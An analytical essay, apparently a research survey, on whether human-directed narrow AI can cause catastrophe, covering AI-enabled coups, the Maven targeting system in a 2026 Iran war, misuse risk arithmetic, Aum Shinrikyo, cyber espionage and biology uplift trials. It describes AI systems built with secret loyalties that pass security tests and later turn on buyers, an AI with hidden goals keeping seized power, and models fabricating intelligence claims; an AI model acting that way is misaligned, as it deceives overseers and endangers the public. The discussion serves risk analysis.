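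He still thought his basic model fitted the facts quite well. Developers were adapting general models to focused roles, and the models had learned a great deal about the world by predicting text, without acting in it. He knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones. In his later work, he calls such arrangements open agencies. He also says he meant services only as a different way of organising AI, not as a substitute for general intelligence or a solution to the problem of controlling AI.

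Drexler's critics were right that businesses would want agents. Developers didn't have to assemble them from hundreds of services, because one general model could do most of the planning and use tools for the rest. General agents also came soon after broad services, which left little time to prepare strong defences first, as Drexler had hoped, and companies are now trying to build those defences while they sell the agents.

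The critics correctly predicted what companies would sell, but that doesn't prove that skill requires agency. Language models had broad knowledge before developers turned them into agents, which supports Drexler and Ngo on what is technically possible. This is weaker evidence about superhuman skill, because the leading models reached that level after developers had begun training them as agents. Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right that the most difficult work requires agency.

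The models' breadth matters less to the narrow-skill view than it might seem. A general model can supply one dangerous skill to someone who has no use for its others, often by answering questions with its tools switched off. A law that banned general agents but let companies offer the same models as chatbots would leave much of that skill available.

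## People supplying the goals for a superhuman tool

Someone who gets one dangerous skill from a chatbot has to supply everything else the plan needs, including choosing the goal, deciding when to act, and noticing when other people become suspicious. In Carlsmith's argument the AI does all of this, because the dangerous systems he describes make their own plans and understand power. One reply is that it doesn't matter whether the planning and awareness come from the person or the machine, as long as the two together have them.

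### Splitting agency between person and machine

A variation on Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment illustrates the reply. In the original, people give a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system understands its situation, plans far ahead, and eventually turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the altered version, the machine is extremely good at production but can't plan strategically and has no concept of power. An ambitious person makes up for this by dividing a scheme into steps the machine can do, making any decision that depends on how rivals will react, hiding the operation, and expanding it as the person's own power grows. Everyone except perhaps that person ends up dead or permanently powerless.

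The altered version doesn't explain how a person would gain power from having the world's best paperclip machine. The machine needs a skill that brings power, which is Carlsmith's first property and the only part of his requirement that the reply keeps. A more plausible case is an intelligence agency with an AI that is extraordinarily good at breaking into foreign computer systems. The agency's officers would choose the targets, decide when to stay hidden, and work out what to do when a target fought back.

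Stuxnet is a similar case that didn't involve AI. The program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme without having any goals or plans of its own. But its makers needed years of planning and detailed intelligence to damage one kind of equipment, so even a clever tool may need a lot of human work to cause harm.

Supporters of the agency view can answer that the officers and their AI together have all three of Carlsmith's properties, so the catastrophe did need an agent. This is true, but it makes the view much less useful as a guide to safety, because developers can't make a tool safe by leaving out agency if any user can supply it. The combination also differs from an autonomous system in how others could prevent or detect the harm and in how far the harm could grow.

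When a person supplies the tool's goals, the ways of preventing harm are more familiar. Police can arrest people, the threat of prison deters some of them, and a company can close their accounts. By contrast, nobody has fully solved the technical problem of stopping an AI from acquiring harmful goals. This advantage disappears if the person supplying the goals also commands the police.

People also leave traces that investigators know how to find, such as messages and payments, whereas an autonomous system might conceal its intentions in calculations that nobody can interpret. But the best evidence of misuse would often be the user's conversations with the model, and a group running its own copy of the model could delete them.

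One person can direct only so many AI systems, so human attention limits how widely they can be used. Suppose an agency has twenty officers who each spend ten hours a day checking an AI's proposals. At an hour per proposal, they can check 200 a day. To check 1,000, the agency has to add eighty officers or cut each check to twelve minutes. The second option is cheaper, so limited attention may reduce how carefully people use the system more than how much they use it.

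### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

Seizing a country normally requires soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A leader would then no longer need their consent, and a tiny group or even one person might take over an established democracy.

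Davidson and colleagues describe several ways people could use AI to stage a coup. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few insiders could keep superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons development, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use these to gain influence until they were strong enough to seize power.

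A smaller plot is also easier to hide. If each conspirator independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody talks is about 8% with fifty conspirators and about 77% with five. By reducing the number of people a plot needs, AI could remove much of the evidence that makes human plots easier to detect than autonomous systems.

It's less clear that this supports the narrow-skill view. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that is more broadly capable than people, and a machine that replaces an army or a civil service has to act with little supervision. Such systems would be general agents, even with goals supplied by someone else. The argument shows that a takeover doesn't require an AI with its own goals, but not that a narrow tool would be enough. The insiders with exclusive access come closest to the narrow case, since they might make considerable progress toward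 a takeover with hacking alone, but they would still need many other abilities to govern the country afterwards.

A coup in one country would not by itself be a catastrophe in the sense of ten million deaths. It could lead to one if the new rulers started a major war, or become existential if they took permanent control of the rest of the world. The proposed safeguards are meant to stop any one group from gaining that much power. They include rules against using AI for coups, tests for secret loyalties in AI systems, and sharing the most capable systems among several organisations. Governments could also buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

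### Dictatorship and war without AI agents

Ngo, who doubts that difficult intellectual work requires much agency, has also surveyed the risks of advanced AI that is narrow and non-agentic. He calls the survey very speculative. The four main questions he draws from it are what would make global totalitarianism more likely, what would make war between great powers more likely, what would make misuse more likely or more harmful, and whether digital minds might be vulnerable to mistreatment.

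Ngo bases his concern about totalitarianism on how oppressed groups gained rights. He thinks the moral concerns of people in power, backed by public opinion, usually mattered more than any increase in the groups' bargaining power. Britain, for example, ended its slave trade at great expense. A ruler who didn't depend on the public could ignore such pressure. The more a regime relied on AI to keep control, the fewer people it would have to share power with, and in the extreme case there might be a single immortal dictator whom nobody could overthrow.

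Ngo worries less about economic inequality by itself. AI could make most people's labour much less valuable, as engines did for horses, but citizens who kept their political power could still demand a share of a much richer economy. He therefore treats inequality mainly as something that could make totalitarianism easier.

Manipulation could do the same. A program could learn to manipulate people from the reactions of huge numbers of them, and the data would stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. Ngo expects governments to act quickly against programs that manipulate individual politicians, since politicians would be the victims. He thinks mass propaganda would be weaker but harder to stop, and might help a totalitarian movement win power. He expects addictive AI to be a public health problem at worst, because people would learn to recognise and avoid it.

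Narrow skill could lead to catastrophe more directly through great-power war. Nuclear powers deter one another partly because each could retaliate after being attacked. Suppose one of them had a program that could locate all of a rival's missile submarines. In a crisis, the rival might fear losing its submarines and fire first. The program would need no goals and no skill beyond interpreting sensor data, and neither government would have to want a war.

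This seems a stronger case for the narrow-skill view than a coup does, because the weapons already exist and a large nuclear war could kill far more than ten million people. The case still depends on whether anyone can build such a program and whether the rival could find another way to hide its submarines.

A much less capable system can also create a crisis if somebody believes its output. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a US special operations analyst whose chatbot produced a fabricated claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship.

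### The Maven system in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a current example of people directing AI in war. It began in 2017 as a project to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that the system now combines images, radar signals and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies possible targets, suggests which unit should attack them and with which weapons, and lets a commander choose by clicking on a screen. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

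The system had included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Claude's role was to scan and summarise relevant documents.

The US-Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days, about one every four minutes. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

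Maven's advantage is speed rather than accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system may have improved since then, but these figures don't show superhuman skill at identifying objects.

The division of labour also differs from the one in the altered paperclip case:

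| What an agent needs | Altered paperclip case | Air campaign against Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person | Political and military leaders |
| Understanding of the situation | The person | Analysts and databases, with Maven combining the information |
| Plan | The person | Maven suggests, officers decide |
| Means to act | The machine | Military forces and their weapons |

In the real campaign, the machine did part of the planning, and people and weapons carried out the physical action. People and machines can therefore divide agency in more than one way, and a machine that supplies no goals can still influence what people decide to do.

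On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 deaths. US databases listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

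The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November. According to Torpey, officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that bad intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven all contributed. Maven recommended the site as a first-day target after staff entered it along with other candidates. Some users had expected the system to flag stale records, though it isn't clear why.

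The officials also said the pace of the attack left less time for extra checks. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch. Sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, out of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

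In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed people instead of AI. They said that analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and that more use of AI might have caught the mistake, since even an internet search would have found the school. But AI might have missed it too. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a military target in 69–72% of simulations by the evaluation company Vals. Internet access helps a model only if it searches for the right thing and takes account of the answer.

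Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that check for reasons to disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work. Amodei called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he didn't know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports Amodei's view that this use of Claude did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

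By May, the US military had barred Anthropic from providing services because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models by October. Switching models doesn't by itself give officers more time to check the work.

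A human decision is a weak safeguard when the person has little time and expects the system to be right. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time available for reviewing targets was "exceedingly small", as one would expect from the calculation about the twenty officers. Human attention could have limited the number of strikes, but the military accepted less checking instead. More than 100,000 personnel now use Maven, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, but having that many users doesn't guarantee that anyone will look carefully at a particular target.

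The strike on Minab was terrible, but its death toll was far below the lowest of the three levels of severity, which starts at thousands of deaths. The wider campaign also gives some support to critics of the narrow-skill view. By July, the US commander reportedly said that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking US forces. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. They could use Maven to help hit thousands of targets, but not to find out whether hitting them would win the war.

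### Whether this is an ordinary dual-use problem

People can use many technologies, including nuclear physics and disease research, for both good and harm. Critics of the split-agency argument say the same is true of AI tools, and that the new danger is a machine that acts on its own. Governments already manage dual-use technologies through measures such as controls on materials, inspections and criminal penalties.

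Those methods fit AI less well in some respects. Every nuclear weapon needs scarce material, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them almost for free. AI systems can also improve, so a rule based on what they can do this year may soon be out of date. Defenders of the argument add that one AI system can help with many kinds of harm, but that is true only of broad systems, so it doesn't support the claim that narrow tools could cause a catastrophe. The ease of copying is a better reply because it applies equally to a model that can do only one thing.

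But the objection is about whether the danger is new, not how large it is. Nuclear weapons are an old problem and have no agency, yet they could still kill hundreds of millions of people. Decades of controls have not fully stopped their spread.

### Recovery, extinction and convergence with autonomous AI

Another objection is that humanity could recover from a disaster caused by human misuse. People who seek power usually want others to rule over, so they have a reason to stop well short of extinction. Probably few people would want to kill everyone.

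Permanent dictatorship is harder to dismiss, because an ambitious person might want it. Dictators die, though, and their successors quarrel or change the policy. An AI that put down rebellions for centuries after the dictator's death, adapting to opponents the dictator had never imagined, would be a general agent even though a person had chosen its goal. Human successors with better surveillance tools might hold power for a very long time, but it's much less certain that they would hold it forever. The objection is therefore fairly strong for existential catastrophes, but it doesn't rule out a war or an attack that kills ten million people.

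The last objection is that any tool powerful enough to cause extinction would arrive alongside equally powerful autonomous systems, which would threaten humanity whether or not anyone misused the tool. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant made a related point about human takeovers. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had hidden goals, the coup would give it an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

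This argument is persuasive for extinction and global takeover, where a person would have to hand over much of the work. It is weaker for lesser catastrophes. For example, a program that finds submarines could make nuclear war more likely even without any autonomous AI.

In 2025, people who worried about human-directed AI could reasonably argue that misuse was the more urgent problem because dangerous skills might arrive well before capable agents, but much of the gap between the two has since closed.

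The danger of an AI seizing power and the danger of people using one to seize power need partly different solutions, even if they arrive together. A perfectly obedient AI would never take power for itself, but its obedience would make it very useful to someone staging a coup. Developers therefore also have to decide which orders a model should refuse, including orders from their own company and from governments that buy the model.

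## Whether the shortage of capable malicious actors limits misuse

Someone who only wants to kill a lot of strangers usually lacks the staff, money and access to the best systems that a president or the head of an AI company would already have if they wanted to seize power. But causing destruction doesn't require being stronger than everyone else, so in *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei worries more about small groups and individuals when the danger is mass killing.

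The usual argument that misuse is limited is that few people want to cause mass death, few know how, and almost nobody is in both groups. If a superhuman tool gives the skill to anyone who asks, limiting misuse depends much more on how few people have the motive.

### Counting the people who have both

The argument can be written as a multiplication:

expected attempts = N × m × c

N is the population, m is the share of people who intend to cause mass death, and c is the share of those people who are capable of a serious attempt. If N is 8 billion and m is 1 in 10 million, 800 people have the intent. Suppose also that each of them who is capable makes one attempt, independently of the others.

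| Share of the 800 who are capable | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | over 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either share. But they show that a world can go from probably having no attempts to almost certainly having several without anyone becoming more malicious.

If each of the eight attempts had a 5% chance of working, the expected number of successes would be 0.4, and the chance of at least one would be 34%. But a tool that made more people capable could increase the number of attempts, and it would probably also raise each attempt's chance of success.

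In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar calculation to work out when a model needs stronger safeguards. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They could roughly estimate these values for cybercrime, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides the attempts further, into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. It models nine kinds of cyberattack and estimates that the AI of the time increased the risk in seven. No single factor explained most of the increase. In a separate exercise on one kind of attack, nine security experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of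 success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Still, the argument that a shortage of capable malicious actors limits misuse depends on the number of attackers, which is one of the quantities experts find hardest to estimate.

### Whether skilled people are less likely to want mass death

Amodei suspects that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. There are exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that most participants in a Swiss project for life scientists considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that research had led to only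 one large case of misuse, the same anthrax attacks.

A negative correlation between skill and the intent to cause harm makes the world safer now but increases the effect of AI. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in general have the skill to carry out an attack, but only 1 in 10,000 of those who intend to do so. Anyone who used the general figure would overestimate the expected number of attempts tenfold. If an AI tool then raised both rates to 1 in 100, skilled people in general would become ten times as common, but capable attackers would become a hundred times as common.

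It isn't certain that the correlation between skill and the motive to attack is negative, because many known terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that if an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed at it will be skilled even if most people with the motive are not. This is reasonable, but it also means we can't learn much about the correlation from successful terrorists alone. We would also need to know about the people who wanted to attack and never managed it.

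The correlation might also come from something AI doesn't supply. A chatbot can give an angry person knowledge, but it may not make them patient enough to follow instructions for months. Amodei thinks the best objection to his concern is this gap between what people could do and what they would do. A biological attack could also infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular victims. Violent people often copy one another, so they may not attempt a new kind of attack just because it has become possible. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change.

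Amodei thinks the shortage of capable malicious actors is flimsy protection. Ideological terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and a biological attack would take only one capable person with the motive. He doesn't expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible, but sees a serious risk of a major one over a few years.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

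In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need material that is very hard to produce, and Bostrom regards this as luck. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour beforehand. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

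The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes or solve global problems together. People also have very diverse motives. Bostrom calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual", and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. That would be more than 8,000 people today, ten times as many as in the invented example.

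The number of malicious actors needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage each could do. Bostrom imagines a technology that lets five semi-skilled people build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, a single success would be enough, and civilisation would probably last only a few years.

This leads to a surprising result about prevention. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know even roughly how destructive a new technology would be. The invented example shows why. Suppose a technology lets each of the 800 people kill somewhere between a million people and all 8 billion, with every tenfold step in that range equally likely. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, as devastation.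 If every attack succeeded and killed different people, the results would be:

| Number of attackers | Deaths each must cause | Chance the technology is destructive enough |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.5 million | 95% |
| 400 | 3 million | 88% |
| 8 | 150 million | 44% |

Halving the number of attackers halves the expected number of attempts but reduces the chance of devastation by only about 8%. Cutting their number a hundredfold reduces that chance much more. Programmes that turn some people away from violence would therefore do little against a technology this dangerous unless something also kept nearly everyone else from using it.

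The calculation assumes that such a technology exists, which is its most doubtful step. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, and the economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Bostrom also expects that some dangerous technologies would at first require expertise and special equipment, so laboratories could protect the world for a few years by screening their staff. An AI tutor that helped beginners gain that expertise might shorten this period.

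### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had the motive, a lot of money and some scientific training. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive known outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

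The biological programme failed. Members released material several times in the early 1990s, but there is no evidence that they harmed anyone. Their leader reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. The cult did more damage with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. That death toll is still far below the threshold for a disaster, which starts at thousands of deaths.

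The best account of the programme is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. Danzig said at its publication that biological work required a hands-on feel that chemical work did not (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Global Security Newswire, 2011). Bleek thinks that the cult faced several separate obstacles, and that overcoming one would only have brought it to the next. A tool that helped with a single step would therefore have made little difference, though one that could diagnose each failure as it happened might have made more.

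Aum's failures are only partly reassuring, because Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more careful group might do better. Repeated failure did not discourage Aum's members, and the police did not discover what the cult had released until after the Tokyo attack. Bleek also warns against generalising from one very strange case.

In the years after Aum, several senior American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions roughly 25 years later. No attack on that scale had happened. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that the risk is tiny. If the chance of such an attack were 5% a year, there would still be a 28%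 chance of 25 years without one. Those years also provide little evidence about attackers with a capable AI adviser.

### Thorstad's scepticism about extreme biological risk

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, argues that Aum did not want to kill everyone, though people who worry about extinction often cite it as a group that did. Aum's leader expected to survive Armageddon with his followers and rebuild the world. Killing everyone except your own group is much harder than killing everyone, because a bunker or vaccine that protected the group could protect other people too. Thorstad says that many groups would like to kill most of humanity, but that sophisticated groups wanting to kill all of it are extremely rare. If so, far fewer people want to cause extinction than want to commit mass murder.

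Later that year, Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks* criticised Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord argues that as more people gain access to biotechnology, it becomes more likely that one of them has malign intent. Thorstad replies that this doesn't show that such a person could use the technology to cause an existential catastrophe. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but Thorstad quotes an expert who judged that in twenty years they never developed one that would change the outcome of a battle compared with the country's existing weapons.

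Thorstad is right that wider access isn't the same as the ability to end the world. But the Soviet example is less decisive, since generals want weapons they can control, whereas someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care about control. One reader objected that amateur biology might be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, so the lack of evidence so far doesn't show that the risk will stay low for the rest of the century.

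Most of Thorstad's argument is also about existential catastrophe. A comment on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* points out that AI could help someone start a terrible pandemic even if the risk of extinction remained tiny. Forecasts for smaller events are less reassuring. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Over 25 years, these yearly risks imply a 7% and a 31% chance, respectively, of at least one such epidemic.

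These are still opinions, and the event they concern would have to be a hundred times deadlier to count as a catastrophe. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that experts still disagree because no real AI-enabled biological attack has happened. Trials that give novices biological tasks with and without AI can measure part of what would make an attacker capable, but not how many people would want to attack.

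### Evidence from AI-assisted cyber operations

Computer crime is easier to study because motives for it are common. Criminals can make money by stealing data, and governments have long spied on one another. If AI is making up for attackers' lack of skill, investigators should already be able to see it.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

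Technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation in the other components. Users' apparent skill is therefore of little help in identifying the most dangerous ones. This fits the idea that AI is replacing some of the skill that attackers used to need.

The scores don't measure the number of successful attacks, however. Guru and colleagues add the components instead of multiplying them, so a user can get a high score without having an identifiable victim. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a rise in scores therefore doesn't imply an equal rise in harm. The data come only from Anthropic, which chose accounts it had enough detail about to analyse, and they exclude attackers it failed to catch. AI classifiers also contribute to the scores, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better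 detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy each attacked many victims, in campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they show what some attackers can now do but not how many are doing it.

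The highest-risk operation in the June study was an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It received the maximum score of 100, although its 30 recorded techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk users. It was unusual because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages by itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations and succeeded against a few. Claude sometimes made things up or presented public information as a secret it had discovered.

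This campaign doesn't fully support either view of dangerous AI. People supplied the goal, so the harm didn't depend on an AI with goals of its own. But the campaign stood out because of Claude's agency, not because its range of techniques was unusual, and testing a model on each technique separately would have missed that agency. The attackers worked for a state, so the campaign also isn't evidence that AI can make a beginner as dangerous as they were. The individual criminals in the September report are better evidence for that.

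Agency also weakens two of the limits on misuse. One person can make more attempts if an agent does most of the work, and an agent can keep working when an impatient person would give up. This applies mainly to crimes committed on a computer. In biology, somebody would still have to do the laboratory work.

### Small shares of large numbers

Attackers exploit only some of the flaws that people find in software. Suppose people find 50,000 flaws in one year and, with AI's help, 100,000 in the next. If attackers exploit 1% of them in both years, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000.

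Although the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1%, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. If a shortage of capable attackers had limited them to 500, the share would have fallen to 0.5%. A steady share would therefore suggest that attackers were keeping up with the growing number of flaws, though it couldn't show whether there were more attackers or the same ones were working faster. It also wouldn't measure damage, since a flaw might affect a handful of computers or millions.

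Small changes in a large total can matter too. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, though the figure could plausibly range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10% increase would cost another $50 billion a year. But that cost would come from many separate crimes, which gives governments and companies time to respond, and nothing in the cyber evidence suggests a route to ten million deaths. The chance that anyone succeeds even once matters most with a weapon that could kill millions at once.

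That chance depends partly on how developers release their models. Anterola and colleagues expect restricted access to cause less harm than public access. They think the harm could be greater if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards. In the invented example, AI increased the expected number of attempts from 0.08 to 8. Safeguards that prevented 90% of the additional attempts would still leave a 58% chance of at least one attempt. Preventing 99% would reduce that chance to 15%, as long as nobody else offered an equally capable model without the safeguards.

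## Biology as a test of whether skill alone is enough

In the invented example, AI multiplied the number of people capable of an attack by a hundred. Nobody knows the real figure, but researchers in biology have started trying to estimate it by giving people laboratory tasks with and without AI.

Biology is the standard example for the narrow-skill view because a contagious disease does some of what an agent would otherwise have to do. Once someone has released a virus, infected people carry it to others, and the outbreak continues even if the attacker is in prison. A hacker who wanted to kill ten million people would have to keep finding new targets while engineers repaired the old ones. An attacker with a sufficiently contagious and deadly virus might have to succeed only once, and the AI might only answer questions. If AI could supply the skill the attacker lacked, this would be a route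 to catastrophe without a general AI agent.

### Design tools and language models

Specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold predict the structure of proteins or design new molecules. They mostly suit people who already have a laboratory and know what to do with the output. A general language model can help a beginner choose a procedure, understand its terms and work out why it failed. Both kinds of tool might therefore make an expert more dangerous, but a language model might also increase the number of people able to cause harm.

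The best-known warning about design tools came from chemistry in 2022. Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software invents possible medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. They set it to seek toxic molecules instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that might be toxic. Urbina found the ease of it surreal, saying, "It wasn't any different from something we had done before."

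The program was narrow and had no goals, so this case closely matches what the narrow-skill view describes. But nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, and some may be harmless or impossible to make. Poisons also don't spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo used sarin, which chemists had discovered in the 1930s, so a shortage of new molecules didn't limit the cult's attacks.

General agents may soon make biological design tools harder to control. Some developers withhold some information about their tools, sometimes to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private will do much less to prevent misuse.

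### Novices at a computer

The main trials have tested language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one longer computer task, either with AI or without it.

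Novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. On a hard virology test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

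The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49% and novices using AI scored 25%, so the novices must have been rejecting or spoiling many of the AI's good answers. AI users who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. An attacker with the same habits could waste weeks of laboratory work on a wrong answer.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. People with it scored 53%, and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had been given the key scientific paper and didn't have to find it. They also report that about 90% of AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, though some may never have asked anything the models would refuse.

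### Novices in a laboratory

None of those tasks involved hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial that did. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for how to reach it.

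The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, since anyone who failed at one of them couldn't have made a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, also gives the results for each task:

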